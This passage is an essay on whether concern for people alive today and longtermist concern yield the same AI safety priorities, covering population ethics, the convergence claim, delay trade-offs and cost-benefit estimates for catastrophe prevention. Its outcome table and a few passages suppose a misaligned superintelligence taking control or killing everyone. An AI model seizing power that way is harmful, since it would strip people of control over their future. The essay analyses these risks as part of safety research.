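# Do concern for people alive today and concern for the long-term future lead to the same AI safety priorities?

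## The two views and what each counts as a loss

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, whether by pursuing goals nobody intended or by helping people who want to do harm. The worst harm discussed in the field is the death of everyone, and there are two different reasons to prevent it. One is that about eight billion people alive today would die. The other is that an enormous number of people who might have lived after them never would. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) put the expected number of future beings at 10²⁴ or more. For readers skeptical of space settlement and conscious machines, they also use 10¹⁴, which assumes ten billion lives a century on Earth for a million years. Even that lower figure means roughly 12,500 future people for each person alive today.

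Many people who work on AI risk hold that if the danger is near and large, concern for people alive today and concern for the long-term future recommend the same AI safety priorities in practice, even though the numbers involved are so far apart. On this view, which we can call the convergence claim, it hardly matters which concern motivates you. Whether the claim is true depends on details that are easy to overlook, especially whose losses are counted.

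### The present-person view and its neighbours

On the present-person view, only the interests of people alive now count when we judge what to do about AI. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, reasons from this view about when to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms humans at nearly every intellectual task. He contrasts it with an impersonal perspective, which also considers all the future generations whose existence depends on what we do, and leaves that perspective for later work. He calls the standpoint he adopts here "person-affecting", but other philosophers use that label for a much wider family of views, so it is important to specify which one is meant.

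The present-person view gives equal weight to everyone alive today, so it differs from self-interest. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* (2022), recommends telling people that unaligned AI might kill them and everyone they know, a message that appeals to both self-interest and concern for others. An eighty-five-year-old woman who expects the danger to arrive in twenty years has almost nothing of her own at stake. But on the present-person view, she has as much reason as anyone to want it averted, because a newborn on another continent counts as much as she does.

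The present-person view is also narrower than concern for everyone who will exist whatever we do. The broader view includes babies already on the way, who will be born under any AI policy a government could adopt today, and perhaps some children not yet conceived. The present-person view excludes both groups.

The wider family of views starts from an intuition that Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), put as "what is bad must be bad for someone". Jan Narveson's version is that we are in favour of making people happy but neutral about making happy people. Melinda Roberts words the intuition more carefully in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*, saying that one future is worse than another only if it is worse, or otherwise bad, for at least one person who does or will exist in it. Because this condition includes people who will exist, the intuition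 does not favour the living, and somebody born into a wretched life in 2200 can satisfy the condition as well as someone alive today can.

Many people who share the intuition also accept what Jeff McMahan named the asymmetry, which holds that creating a child whose life is worse than no life makes the world worse, while declining to create a happy child is no loss. This view is easily confused with the present-person view, because on both the only loss from extinction is the lives of those who die. The two differ over futures full of misery. A thousand years of suffering minds, a central case of what the literature calls suffering risks, is a catastrophe on the asymmetric view but no loss on the present-person view if the suffering starts after everyone now alive has died.

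Critics find the asymmetry incoherent because it counts a miserable life against a future but does not count a happy life in its favour. Roberts answers that the miserable child suffers her loss in a future where she exists, while the happy child who never exists loses out only in a future that does not contain her. One can hold that losses of the second kind carry no moral weight without giving anyone a lower moral status. This seems enough to answer the charge of inconsistency, but it gives little reason to accept the asymmetry to readers who never found it plausible.

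Plain neutrality about new lives is harder to defend. On the simplest version, adding a person anywhere within some band of wellbeing leaves the world exactly as good as before. John Broome has argued that this cannot be right. Suppose Ann could exist at either of two levels of wellbeing within the band, one higher than the other. If each addition leaves the world exactly as good as it would be without Ann, the two additions must be equally good, yet the one at the higher level is plainly better. A looser neutrality avoids this problem by holding that a new life makes the world neither better nor worse nor precisely equal in value. But Steele (2022), in *Neutrality about creating good lives*, points out that neutrality does not forbid us to offset an extreme deterioration in present lives with enough extra good lives in expectation, which Steele, following Broome, calls "greedy neutrality".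 Being neutral about astronomical numbers of future lives is therefore not enough to protect living people from being outweighed by them. The present-person view does protect living people, though bluntly, by leaving those numbers out.

### Longtermism

MacAskill (2019), in a later edit to *‘Longtermism’*, defines longtermism as the view that "positively influencing the longterm future is a key moral priority of our ...". Strong longtermism is the view that it is *the* key moral priority. In 2017 he had proposed using "longtermism" for something close to the stronger claim, but he changed his mind because he guessed that most people would find the weaker claim attractive and balk at the stronger one. He notes that environmentalists claim that protecting the environment is important, without claiming that it is always the most important thing. Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025), in *Essays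 on Longtermism*, use nearly the same wording as the weaker definition. MacAskill has since also described longtermism in terms of protecting the interests of future generations.

Greaves and MacAskill state the strong version more precisely. Their main thesis concerns the most important decisions people face today, such as how a society spends unrestricted money or which career a graduate chooses. They claim that any option close to the best overall in those decisions is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future. The far future begins at some surprisingly distant date, say a hundred years from now, and "good" means good in prospect, given what we know when we choose. If they are right, we can search for the best options by looking at far-future effects first.

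The case for prioritising the long-term future depends heavily on the expected number of future beings, and even a tiny chance of a vast population can greatly increase that number. A 50% chance that nobody comes after us would only halve it, while a 0.01% credence that biological humans fill the Milky Way adds at least 10³² lives. Greaves and MacAskill have some sympathy with readers who dislike relying on tiny credences in speculative scenarios, so they also consider a much lower estimate of 10¹⁴.

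Longtermism is a claim about what to prioritize, while an impersonal view is a claim about what has value. An impersonal view counts the welfare of everyone who might exist, including people whose existence depends on our choices. The standard example is total utilitarianism, which adds up all wellbeing across time. People who hold one view usually hold the other, but neither entails the other. Someone may count every possible future person and still doubt that we can predictably help them. Greaves once suggested a definition of longtermism that would have included such a person, but MacAskill rejected it because he wanted a word for people who think we should try to improve the long-run future.

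A person can also see no value in creating happy people and still be a longtermist. Greaves and MacAskill concede that, on a person-affecting approach, premature extinction is in itself at worst neutral. They then turn to futures in which a superintelligence takes over or a dictator uses one to entrench himself, and a vast population exists in either case. They argue that improving the lives in those futures is good on nearly every plausible theory of population. Their argument is less robust to disagreement in other parts of ethics. *Strong longtermism and the challenge from anti-aggregative moral views*, a later working paper from the Global Priorities Institute, argues that strong longtermism conflicts deeply with moral views that resist adding up benefits across different people.

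The word "long-term" also misleads people about when longtermists expect trouble, because it describes only what they value. Greaves and MacAskill connect near-term events to the distant future through what they call a persistent state, a condition that lasts for an extremely long time once the world is in it. Extinction is the clearest case, since humans are very unlikely to evolve again. If events in the next five years could tip the world into such a state, a longtermist has strong reason to worry more about those years than about any later century. Alexander observed in 2022 that the typical biosecurity project with longtermist funding focused on pandemics in the next 10 or 30 years.

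"Existential risk" includes extinction and anything else that would permanently and drastically curtail what intelligent life from Earth could become, though people tend to take it to mean only extinction. MacAskill grants that someone might work hard to reduce existential risk for the present generation's sake alone, if the risk this century is high and we can do a lot about it. The present-person view need not be short-sighted, because it covers the whole period until the last person now living dies, which could be far off if superintelligence made very long lives possible.

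### Delay, and who is there to harm

If governments agreed to hold back superintelligence for ten years, people's careers and incomes would change, they would move to different cities, and different couples would meet. Couples who would have met anyway would conceive at different times. Conceiving even a moment earlier or later usually produces a different child, because a different sperm and egg make a different person. After a few decades, nearly every child born would be someone who would never have existed without the delay. Parfit asked how many of us could claim that we would still have been born if nobody had invented railways and motor cars. Advanced AI would probably affect daily life at least as much.

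Suppose that in the hurried world, people born late in the century have poorer institutions and harder lives, though still well worth living. Delay would not have given them better lives, because different people would have been born instead. Hurrying therefore left none of them worse off than they would otherwise have been, so if something can be bad only by being bad for someone, our hurry was not bad on their account. This is the non-identity problem. In Parfit's example, a community uses up its resources, does slightly better for two centuries, and leaves a much lower quality of life to everyone afterwards. Most people who think about the case remain convinced that the community did wrong.

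Some philosophers, including David Boonin, accept the uncomfortable conclusion. More of them think the problem refutes the person-affecting intuition and adopt an impersonal view, on which it doesn't matter that the better-off people are different people. But total utilitarianism, which is one such view, leads to what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that a vast population with lives barely worth living can be better than a smaller one that flourishes. Roberts thinks the person-affecting intuition can survive, because just before we choose, any particular future person has a minuscule chance of existing whether we hurry or wait. On this argument, the tiny chances cancel out, and the remaining difference is that this person, if she exists, can expect to do better if we wait. Other philosophers have disputed this argument.

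To persuade readers who hold person-affecting views, Greaves and MacAskill need a version of those views that can compare futures with different populations. "Narrow" person-affecting views make any two such futures incomparable, and Greaves and MacAskill reject them as implausible for that reason. "Wide" views typically match the people in the smaller population with people in the larger one and compare wellbeing within each pair, even when the two are different people. Wide views tend to agree with total utilitarianism about AI catastrophes that leave a large population behind.

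For AI policy, then, the intermediate views differ less from the two main views than they seem to. If we count only people who will exist whatever we do, and accept the non-identity point that our choices change who is born, hardly anyone born more than a year or so from now counts. This is almost the same as the present-person view. People who hold a wide view instead agree with longtermists on most questions other than extinction.

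This puzzle doesn't arise for people already alive, because no policy can change who they are. Bostrom counts 170,000 deaths a day from disease, ageing and other causes, or about 620 million over a ten-year delay. A successful superintelligence might have saved some of those people, and for them the delay is worse in the ordinary sense that they die sooner.

### Five outcomes

Whether something counts as a loss depends on what it is compared with. The table's baseline is a good future that arrives soon, in which AI does what people intend and its benefits spread widely. The last column combines longtermism with an impersonal view of value.

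| Outcome | Present-person view | Asymmetric view | Longtermism, impersonal view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction in the next decade | Everyone alive dies, about eight billion people | The same; happy people who never exist are no loss | The same deaths, plus 10¹⁴ or more lives that never happen |
| AI takes control and people survive | Anything from mild to terrible, depending on how the AI treats those now alive | The same, plus any miserable lives later on | Potentially as large as extinction, depending on the AI's goals |
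| A lasting dictatorship | Severe for those who live under it, and over when they die | Severe, and growing with every later life that is worse than none | Very large, since nothing better may ever replace it |
| A mediocre but safe future | Small, and perhaps still a gain on life today | Small, if nobody's life is miserable | Possibly most of what the future could have held |
| A good future fifty years late | Very large for the many who die before it comes | Much the same, plus any misery in the extra years | Tiny in proportion, if the wait adds no other danger |

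A longtermist also counts the same eight billion deaths, and all the other harms to living people, as losses. The two views differ in how much weight they give these harms relative to everything else, and this matters in practice when protecting one thing means giving up some of another.

The entry for AI takeover is the least certain. Greaves and MacAskill expect a ruling superintelligence to keep power for as long as civilisation lasts, so its goals matter a great deal. It might build a huge workforce of AIs, and if those AIs have moral status, their wellbeing matters too. On a strictly impersonal view, a takeover that filled the galaxy with flourishing artificial minds might not be a loss, though this would not comfort many people alive today.

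The two views disagree more sharply about mediocre futures. In his reply to Alexander, MacAskill describes the risk that we solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what we intend, and then somebody uses AI to lock in highly suboptimal values. He thinks a large share of the future's expected value is lost this way. This is a personal estimate with no calculation behind it, but given his concern for the long-term future, it is hard to dispute that this risk lowers expected value. Someone who holds the present-person view may see no loss in the same future, because everyone now living is safe and comfortable.

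The positions reverse when a good future arrives late, because the delay is a greater loss for people alive today than for the long-term future. Bostrom takes the average person to have about 40 years left, so most people now alive would die during a fifty-year wait. At today's rate, there would be about 3.1 billion deaths in that time. A man who dies of old age a few years before the good future arrives misses it as completely as someone whom a hostile AI kills next year, though he gets his ordinary decades first. Fifty years is only one part in twenty thousand of a civilisation that lasts a million years. Bostrom showed in 2003 that, on an impersonal view, even very long delays can in theory be the best choice if they lower existential risk.

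## The claim that the choice of view makes no practical difference

The convergence claim is that people who count only the living and people who care most about the distant future should support the same work to prevent an AI catastrophe, even though they would describe the loss from one very differently. In much the same way, a tenant and a landlord both want working smoke alarms, though they would lose different things in a fire.

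In 2022, Alexander asked whether longtermists ever reach different conclusions from "thoughtful" short-termists, by whom he meant people planning for the next hundred years. He answered "pretty rarely, in ways that rarely affect real practice". Earlier that year, Neel Nanda had said much the same of his own work in *Post 45*. Nanda works full-time on reducing existential risk from AI. He is also highly skeptical of total utilitarianism, has some sympathy for person-affecting views, and gives people alive now much more weight than people in the distant future. He saw "basically no important implications for my actions" in these views. He thought a 1% chance that AI causes human extinction within his lifetime was reason enough to work on the problem, whatever one thinks about future generations, and he estimated the chance at 10–20%.

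The journalist Matthew Yglesias made the case to a wider readership in *What's long-term about "longtermism"?* (2022), an essay in his newsletter Slow Boring. He imagines a researcher studying a bed net programme who discovers a malaria parasite likely to wipe out humanity within the lifetime of people now alive. She would have to persuade others that the parasite was real, but she wouldn't have to convert them to the outlook that led her to study bed nets. Yglesias thinks AI risk is similar. In his view, the claim that current AI research might well kill everyone within 20 to 40 years is very controversial, but adding that we should try hard to stop it makes the claim no more controversial.

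Committed longtermists have said similar things. In *The Case for Longtermism* (2022), MacAskill finds "remarkable overlap" between the best ways to help people living now and the best ways to help future generations, and he lists controlling AI among the measures that do both. In *EA and Longtermism* (2023), Zabel wrote that her priorities no longer depended on longtermism. At the time, she led a team at Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, that drew people into longtermist work.

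### Five premises

None of these writers sets out the whole argument step by step. It seems to depend on five premises:

1. Advanced AI could kill everyone within the lifetimes of people now alive.
2. The chance that it will do so is large.
3. We can reduce that chance at a tolerable cost.
4. Whatever reduces it for people alive today also protects the long-term future.
5. Nothing else that longtermists want competes for the same money, people and political effort.

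Alexander took his timeline from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra on transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world roughly as much as the industrial revolution did. Cotra gave it a 10% chance of arriving by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. By the time Yglesias wrote, Cotra had moved her median date to 2040. These estimates are now out of date, and the argument doesn't depend on any one of them, but it does matter whether the danger comes in 2040 or in 2090. Most of today's adults will have died of other causes by 2090, so on the present-person view a catastrophe then would be a much smaller loss than one in 2040, while on the longtermist view the loss would be about the same.

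A high probability of catastrophe directly supports the second premise, because the two claims are nearly identical. It also supports the first if most of that probability falls within the next few decades. It doesn't settle the other three, although people sometimes write as though it did.

If the probability of catastrophe were 60% and nobody could change it, neither view would give us a reason to work on AI safety. If the probability were only 2% and a modest research programme could halve it, the programme would save 80 million living people in expectation. How much we can reduce the risk matters as much as how large it is, but we have much less evidence about how much we can reduce it. *Convergence thesis between longtermism and neartermism* (2022), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, for example, estimates the size of the risk from the philosopher Toby Ord's figure of a one-in-six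 chance of existential catastrophe this century. Spread evenly over the century, this gives each of us about a 1 in 600 chance of dying this way each year, roughly thirty times the average person's chance of dying of malaria. One reader replied that Ord's figure isn't only for deaths, because it includes collapses from which civilisation never recovers. Another accepted that the risk might be large but expected it to be so hard to reduce that, counting only present lives, malaria nets would still be the better buy.

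The word "tolerable" in the third premise also covers both expense and delay. People on both sides can weigh expense in much the same way, at least to begin with, but delay means that some people alive today will die before the benefits arrive. A comment under Alexander's post gives an extreme example. We could switch on an AI today that has a one-in-a-trillion chance of killing everyone and will otherwise be wonderful, or wait a hundred years for one that is a thousand times safer. The short-termist switches it on and the longtermist waits. The commenter added that nobody should take numbers like these seriously, which is fair, but the same disagreement arises whenever the wait is long and the remaining risk is small.

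The fourth premise is more secure. Whatever stops AI from killing everyone in 2035 saves the people alive then and keeps a long future possible, but it doesn't guarantee that future. Mathers (2025), in *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*, summarizes the philosopher David Thorstad's objection that an intervention can block one extinction event and leave humanity exposed to the next. For this reason, longtermists usually want risk to fall to a low level and stay there, which some of them call existential security. Someone who counts only people alive today wants the lowest possible risk during their lifetimes, and has little reason to seek protection that lasts long after them.

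The two views also differ over disasters that kill almost everyone. If a disaster killed 100% of people instead of 99%, about 80 million more people now alive would die. On the present-person view, that increase is as bad as one from 80% to 81%. For a longtermist, losing the last 1% may be the worst part of the disaster, since those survivors might have rebuilt. Nanda says he doesn't care much about this distinction but that a longtermist would. The distinction probably matters more for pandemics than for AI, because measures that help a few people survive a plague, such as refuges, may do nothing against a hostile superintelligence.

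### Growth, values and long odds

The fifth premise is about competition, and Alexander's own exceptions to the convergence claim all concern it. One is economic growth. A longtermist might pay to raise the growth rate by 0.01% a year if the effect compounds over many centuries. This would make the economy only about half a percent larger after fifty years, which hardly anyone would notice, but about 2.7 times as large after ten thousand years. Another exception is work that gradually shifts a civilisation's values towards human flourishing, since its benefits also take a long time to appear.

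Alexander thinks neither exception matters much in practice. He expects AI to cause a technological singularity within the next hundred years, which will either end civilisation or solve most of our problems. Longtermists who work on growth or values mostly hope to affect which of these happens, so they do the same things as a sensible person planning for the next century. In a comment under the post, Nanda also doubted that spreading longtermist ideas would matter much if powerful AI was less than twenty years away.

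This answer holds as long as the transition to advanced AI has only two possible results. But if the transition could also go well for everyone alive and still leave the world with poor values for a very long time, there is a reason to work on values besides keeping living people alive. That work is more urgent if the transition is near, because there is less time before somebody decides what AI systems should value. Nanda also saw that a good transition for living people could leave poor values in place, and asked MacAskill whether he had this in mind.

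Alexander's remaining exception compares a certain benefit with a small chance of avoiding extinction. Suppose we could either lift a billion people out of poverty for certain or prevent a nuclear war that has a 1% chance of killing all ten billion people on Earth. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each option is worth 100 million lives. A short-termist is indifferent between them, while a longtermist strongly prefers to prevent the war because extinction would also keep future generations from being born.

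Alexander admits that he had to make the benefit certain to get this result, and that nobody has such an option. Real donors choose between smaller benefits. Avoiding a one-in-a-million chance of apocalypse is worth 7,000 lives in expectation. By his estimate, saving that many lives through the charities that the evaluator GiveWell recommends would cost $30 million, a little over $4,000 each. He thinks that anyone with $30 million to spend on preventing extinction could reduce the risk by much more than one in a million. If he is right, donors should choose prevention whether they care about people alive today or the long-term future. But he gives no evidence for this, and admits that we can't reliably calculate probabilities that small. The conclusion depends on how much it costs to reduce the risk, and people who have tried to estimate that cost disagree about whether the benefit to living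 people alone can justify it.

### How long the agreement can last

In a comment replying to Alexander, MacAskill said that "maybe" people focused on the near term and longtermists agree about what is best to do, but that he personally didn't think so. He does strongly believe that global catastrophes are an enormously important problem even in the near term, and that a sane world would do far more about them even if everyone cared only about the next twenty years. But he called the agreement "a very fragile state of affairs" and didn't want to place much weight on it.

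He thought it could easily break down as more money and attention went into reducing existential risk, or as the evidence changed. More money matters because funders tend to take the cheapest opportunities first, so each further reduction costs more. Eli Lifland objected to the convergence claim in *Prioritizing x risks may require caring about future people* (2022), and one commenter there guessed that the first percentage point of risk reduction might cost $10 billion and the next $100 billion or more. Each point still saves the same number of living people, so at some price a person who counts only them will find a better use for the money, while a longtermist will still want to fund further reductions.

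MacAskill worried more generally about promoting a means when what you care about is the goal. If you tell people to eat less meat for their health, some will give up beef and eat more chicken. Campaigners against nuclear power in the 1970s left behind environmentalists who hate one of the best clean technologies we have. Preventing an AI catastrophe is likewise a means to a good long-term future, and MacAskill described three ways people who adopted the means without the goal could let longtermists down.

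First, people who work on AI safety to protect those alive today could overlook the danger that somebody uses well-aligned AI to lock in poor values. A person who took up AI safety so that she and her family wouldn't die has no obvious reason to work on this. She might have one if she expected to live under the resulting regime and thought it would be cruel. If she thought it would be comfortable, she would probably consider her work finished.

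MacAskill also feared that some people who care only about the present generation would want AI sooner. They may realise how good aligned AI could be for them, bringing, in his words, "a digital immortality of bliss", and decide that the risk is small by comparison. They would then become accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible. He said this view was already common in Silicon Valley.

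Of the three problems for the convergence claim, this seems to me the most serious. It can arise without any change in the world or the evidence. A seventy-year-old woman can agree with Alexander that AI might kill her and everyone she knows, put the chance at 5%, and still prefer that risk to dying of old age while she waits for something safer. She could reach the same conclusion if she gave equal weight to everyone now alive, because a great many of them are old or ill. She would change her mind only if she believed both that the danger is near and large and that waiting reduces it by enough to make up for the people who die in the meantime.

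MacAskill's last scenario was that AI progress might slow considerably over the next ten years, making near-term risk look lower. People who had come to AI safety out of fear for their own lives would then move on to other things, while longtermists would look for the next best way to help the future. There has been little sign of this slowdown so far. *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (Hutchinson, May 2026) described AI progress as continuous and medium-fast.

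Hutchinson's impression is that longtermists a decade ago mostly worried about events that would kill everyone, and that they now worry much more about a small group of humans using AI to seize extreme power. Her possible reasons include that alignment looks more promising than some people expected and that American government is in a worse state. She also suspects that the shift is partly due to people following the general mood, and she isn't sure how far to follow the shift herself.

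MacAskill replied with a survey from a summit on existential security that February. Its sixteen respondents ranked concentration of human power through AI as the top priority for a talented person's time, ahead of misaligned AI that seeks power. Biological risks came fifth. MacAskill warned that the respondents were probably not representative. He also thought that, within the effective altruism and AI safety communities, work on AI safety still received ten to a hundred times as much money and labour as work on concentration of power.

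Not every change of this kind divides the two views, since people alive today would suffer under a dictator too. Hutchinson notes that many measures help with both dangers: a pause in AI development gives the world time to prepare for all sorts of risks, and good protection for whistleblowers at AI companies makes it more likely that we hear about them. The two views differ more clearly further down the survey's list, where respondents ranked the governance of space and the wellbeing and rights of AI systems. In 2023, Zabel could already imagine that caring for digital minds would come to seem more important than reducing the risk of misalignment, and that the two aims would conflict.

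*Talking about longtermism isn't very important* (2025) defends the convergence claim but makes an exception of this kind. It argues that nobody needs longtermism to regard existential risk as a top priority, because an AI catastrophe could be the most likely reason that you and your family die even if it isn't very likely. It accepts that longtermism may be necessary to motivate work on making a surviving civilisation better, but suggests that even there the practical advice may be familiar, such as strengthening institutions and making power less concentrated. In the first reply, a co-author of Carl Shulman's work on the cost of prevention said that concern for future people does determine whether existential risk is a top priority, because charities can help present people and animals more cheaply. Another reader expected the agreement to last perhaps a few decades, until governments have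 taken the cheap opportunities and longtermists have to concentrate on things that only they want.

MacAskill turned this expectation into advice for longtermists in Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), an online debate. The US government values each life it expects to save by reducing risk at about $10 million. On that basis, Americans should be willing to pay over $1 trillion for a reduction of a tenth of a percentage point in the chance of a catastrophe that would kill them all. He doesn't expect anyone to spend that much, and Tremlett doubted that a figure meant for small safety decisions could be used this way. But MacAskill concludes that people will increasingly pay to prevent extinction out of ordinary self-interest, while very few will ever pay to improve the distant future. A longtermist choosing a career may therefore do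 more good by working to improve the distant future. In *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (2025), he says that even if we survive, we will probably achieve only a small fraction of the future's potential value.

The more reason living people have to prevent their own extinction, the more of that work they will probably do themselves, and the less a longtermist adds by joining them. Longtermists and people focused on the present can therefore agree completely about what the world as a whole should do and still have good reason to spend the next million dollars differently. For now this is mostly a prediction, because nobody has yet come close to mobilising the sums that MacAskill describes.

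### Four degrees of agreement

*Convergence thesis between longtermism and neartermism* gives some reasons to expect overlap that don't depend on a high probability of catastrophe. It suggests that the best plan you could make for the next trillion years would probably be the same as the best one for the next hundred billion. Planners rarely go into detail beyond 10 to 25 years, and most people alive today can expect to live longer than that. So anyone who cares about either present or future people should want the world of 2050 to be well prepared for whatever comes next. The post also notes that governments neglect even the near future. For example, a British national risk register looks only two years ahead.

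A critic replied that "good shape" would mean different things to different people, since longtermists will want to build whatever abilities serve longtermist goals. The critic added that economic growth, which the post's writer proposed as a shared aim, will on average advance AI capabilities more than AI safety. The writer had claimed only that agreement would not be surprising, found the case "a bit contrived", and suspected that the answer depends on who is asking. A programmer choosing between safety research and earning money to donate might choose differently under the two views, while a policymaker might conclude under either that she should improve the institutions within her reach.

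Some of this disagreement arises because "the same priorities" can mean several things. Two officials in the same government, one who counts only people alive today and one who is a longtermist, might agree only that an AI catastrophe matters and that somebody should try to prevent it. Yglesias defends this part of the claim most firmly, and it requires little of anyone who accepts it. He says that he does almost everything in his power to help with the problem and also that he is barely doing anything, because a columnist can usefully add so little.

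The officials might also agree about which work should come first, such as alignment research and tests of new models for dangerous behaviour. Nanda's remark about his own career is a claim of this sort, and Alexander's remark about practice seems to be one too. Competition from other longtermist aims begins to matter here, because an office with ten staff can't prioritise everything.

Both officials could fund the same safety researchers and still vote on opposite sides of a proposal to delay superintelligence by ten years, because one would be thinking of the people who will die during the delay and the other of the much larger number who might never live. Alexander, Nanda and Yglesias do not discuss in these pieces how fast anyone should build advanced AI, so their examples can't show that the two views agree about it.

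Finally, the officials want different budgets, though this may not show while a government spends very little on preventing an AI catastrophe, because both can then ask for more. The official who counts only the living will stop asking once the next million dollars would save more of them if spent on hospitals. The longtermist will want to keep increasing the budget well beyond that point.

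## How much to spend on prevention

An official who counts only people alive today has to decide when the next million dollars would do more good elsewhere. Governments already make this decision about crash barriers and air pollution rules by putting a price on small reductions in the risk of death. Economists call that price the value of a statistical life.

Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. The value of a statistical life is then $10 million. This value applies to small risks spread over many people, since hardly anybody would accept $10 million in exchange for certain death. Economists estimate it by asking people what they would pay, or from what people spend on bike helmets and smoke alarms and how much extra an employer must offer someone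 to service a nuclear reactor. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

### A package for under $400 billion

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, use this price to argue that the US government should do much more to prevent catastrophes even if future generations don't matter. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and they consider nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI. Their risk estimates come mainly from Toby Ord, who puts the risk over a century at 5% for full-scale nuclear war, 3% for engineered pandemics and 10% for AI. The combined risk is at least 17%, or about 1.85% per decade if it stays constant. On that basis, the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten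 years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. This may be too high, since Ord's figure for AI also covers outcomes other than death.

Shulman and Thornley then propose a package of measures that they expect to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to cut the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. With fewer than 9 billion people in the world, a catastrophe that kills 5 billion has at least a 5 in 9 chance of killing any given American. A cut of 0.1 points therefore lowers each American's chance of death by at least 0.055 points, which saves 181,500 lives in expectation across 330 million Americans. At $7 million each, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.

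Cost-benefit analysis gives less weight to benefits that arrive later. Shulman and Thornley discount at 7% a year and assume that the government pays the full cost at the start and gets all the safety at the end of the ten years. This reduces the benefit from $1.27 trillion to $646 billion, which is still more than 1.5 times the cost. About 80% of the life-years saved would go to Americans who are already alive. Their share alone is worth about $517 billion, so the package would be worth its cost even if the analysis ignored everyone born from now on.

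These inputs are deliberately cautious. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 points is a better guess at what the package would achieve, which would make the benefits over 5 times the costs. Also using the Department's main value of $11.8 million and a 3% discount rate raises the ratio to over 20.

All of these ratios depend on a fall in risk that nobody can measure. Shulman and Thornley claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least 1 in 1,000 of the possible worlds that match ours as far as we can tell. That seems modest, since 0.1 percentage points is only about a twentieth of the risk they start from. The better guess of 0.5 points is more than a quarter of that risk, which is harder to accept because measures against pandemics take about $300 billion of the roughly $320 billion they itemise. On Ord's estimate, ending the risk from engineered pandemics altogether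 would remove only about 0.3 points per decade. Shulman and Thornley think the true pandemic figure is higher, because a pandemic can kill 5 billion people without ending civilisation for good, but much of the 0.5 points would probably still have to come from nuclear weapons and AI.

AI safety and governance get up to $10 billion of the package, about 3% of the itemised cost, although AI accounts for more than half of the risk on Ord's figures. The ratio for the whole package is therefore a poor guide to AI spending, but we can use the same prices to calculate a break-even risk reduction for AI alone, the smallest fall in the probability of catastrophe that makes the cost worthwhile. If a reduction of 0.1 percentage points is worth $646 billion, $10 billion breaks even by cutting the risk by about 0.0015 points, or 1 in 65,000. Ord's 10% per century is roughly 1% per decade, so the money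 would have to remove about one seven-hundredth of the decade's risk. Safety work would miss that target only if it were close to useless, or did some harm by speeding up AI development.

### Whose lives the test counts

A government that applies this test considers only what its own citizens would pay for their own safety. The present-person view counts foreigners equally, which increases the benefits. Cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points saves at least 5 million lives worldwide in expectation. But counting foreigners also means comparing the package with cheaper ways of saving lives abroad. The package costs about $80,000 per expected life saved, while Alexander's figure for the charities that GiveWell recommends was a little over $4,000.

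So a package that is a bargain for American taxpayers looks expensive compared with malaria nets. To match GiveWell's charities, the $10 billion for AI would have to cut the risk by nearly 0.05 percentage points, about thirty times the American break-even figure. It might well do so, since that reduction is less than a twentieth of the risk Ord estimates. But this is a much stronger claim, and Shulman and Thornley don't make it. The charities probably couldn't spend hundreds of billions of dollars as cost-effectively as they spend money now, so the comparison matters more for the next few million dollars than for a national budget.

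Ord raised a different problem in comments on a version of the paper posted online. With the cautious inputs, the package as a whole only just passes. Unless every part is equally good, the weaker parts must fail, and a careful government would fund only the better ones. He added that Britain has about a fifth of America's population and values a life at about a fifth as much, so the same package's benefits to Britain would be about one twenty-fifth as large.

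Thornley agreed that the point about the weaker parts was important. He thought that each measure would plausibly pass on its own with more reasonable inputs in place of the cautious ones, and that smaller countries could join a coalition and share the cost. The paper gives the example of a measure that costs $1 trillion and cuts the risk by 0.1 points, which is too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a group of nations. Ord replied that international agreements are notoriously hard to reach even when they serve everyone's interests. His objection weakens the case for the AI part of the package less than the case for the rest, because $10 billion is a small enough sum to be easier to justify.

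### A share of national income

Shulman and Thornley estimate the cost of a list of projects. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones instead asks what share of its income a country should give up to make human extinction from AI less likely. In earlier work he had asked how much risk is worth running for faster growth, but here he assumes that somebody will build advanced AI. He begins with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3% and led Americans to give up nearly 4% of GDP in lost activity. He concedes that nobody thinks 4% was exactly the right amount.

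His model has one representative person, an average American of about 40, who divides her income between consumption and prevention for a period of ten years. At the end of the period, AI either kills everyone or it doesn't. She chooses her spending on prevention, x, to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V

where c is what she has left to consume, u is the satisfaction she gets from it, δ(x) is the catastrophe probability given what she spends, V is the value of the rest of her life, and β discounts that value because it lies in the future. In the main version V includes nothing for future generations. She should keep spending until the last dollar of consumption she gives up is worth exactly as much to her as the extra chance of survival it buys. If s is the share of income she spends on prevention, this condition becomes

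s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × catastrophe probability × value of life

Effectiveness here means the percentage by which the probability falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is $10 million divided by annual consumption per head of $56,000, or about 180. Jones first tries what he regards as low figures: an effectiveness of 0.01 and a probability of 1%. Multiplying these by 180 gives 1.8%, so even with low figures it could make sense to spend that share of GDP.

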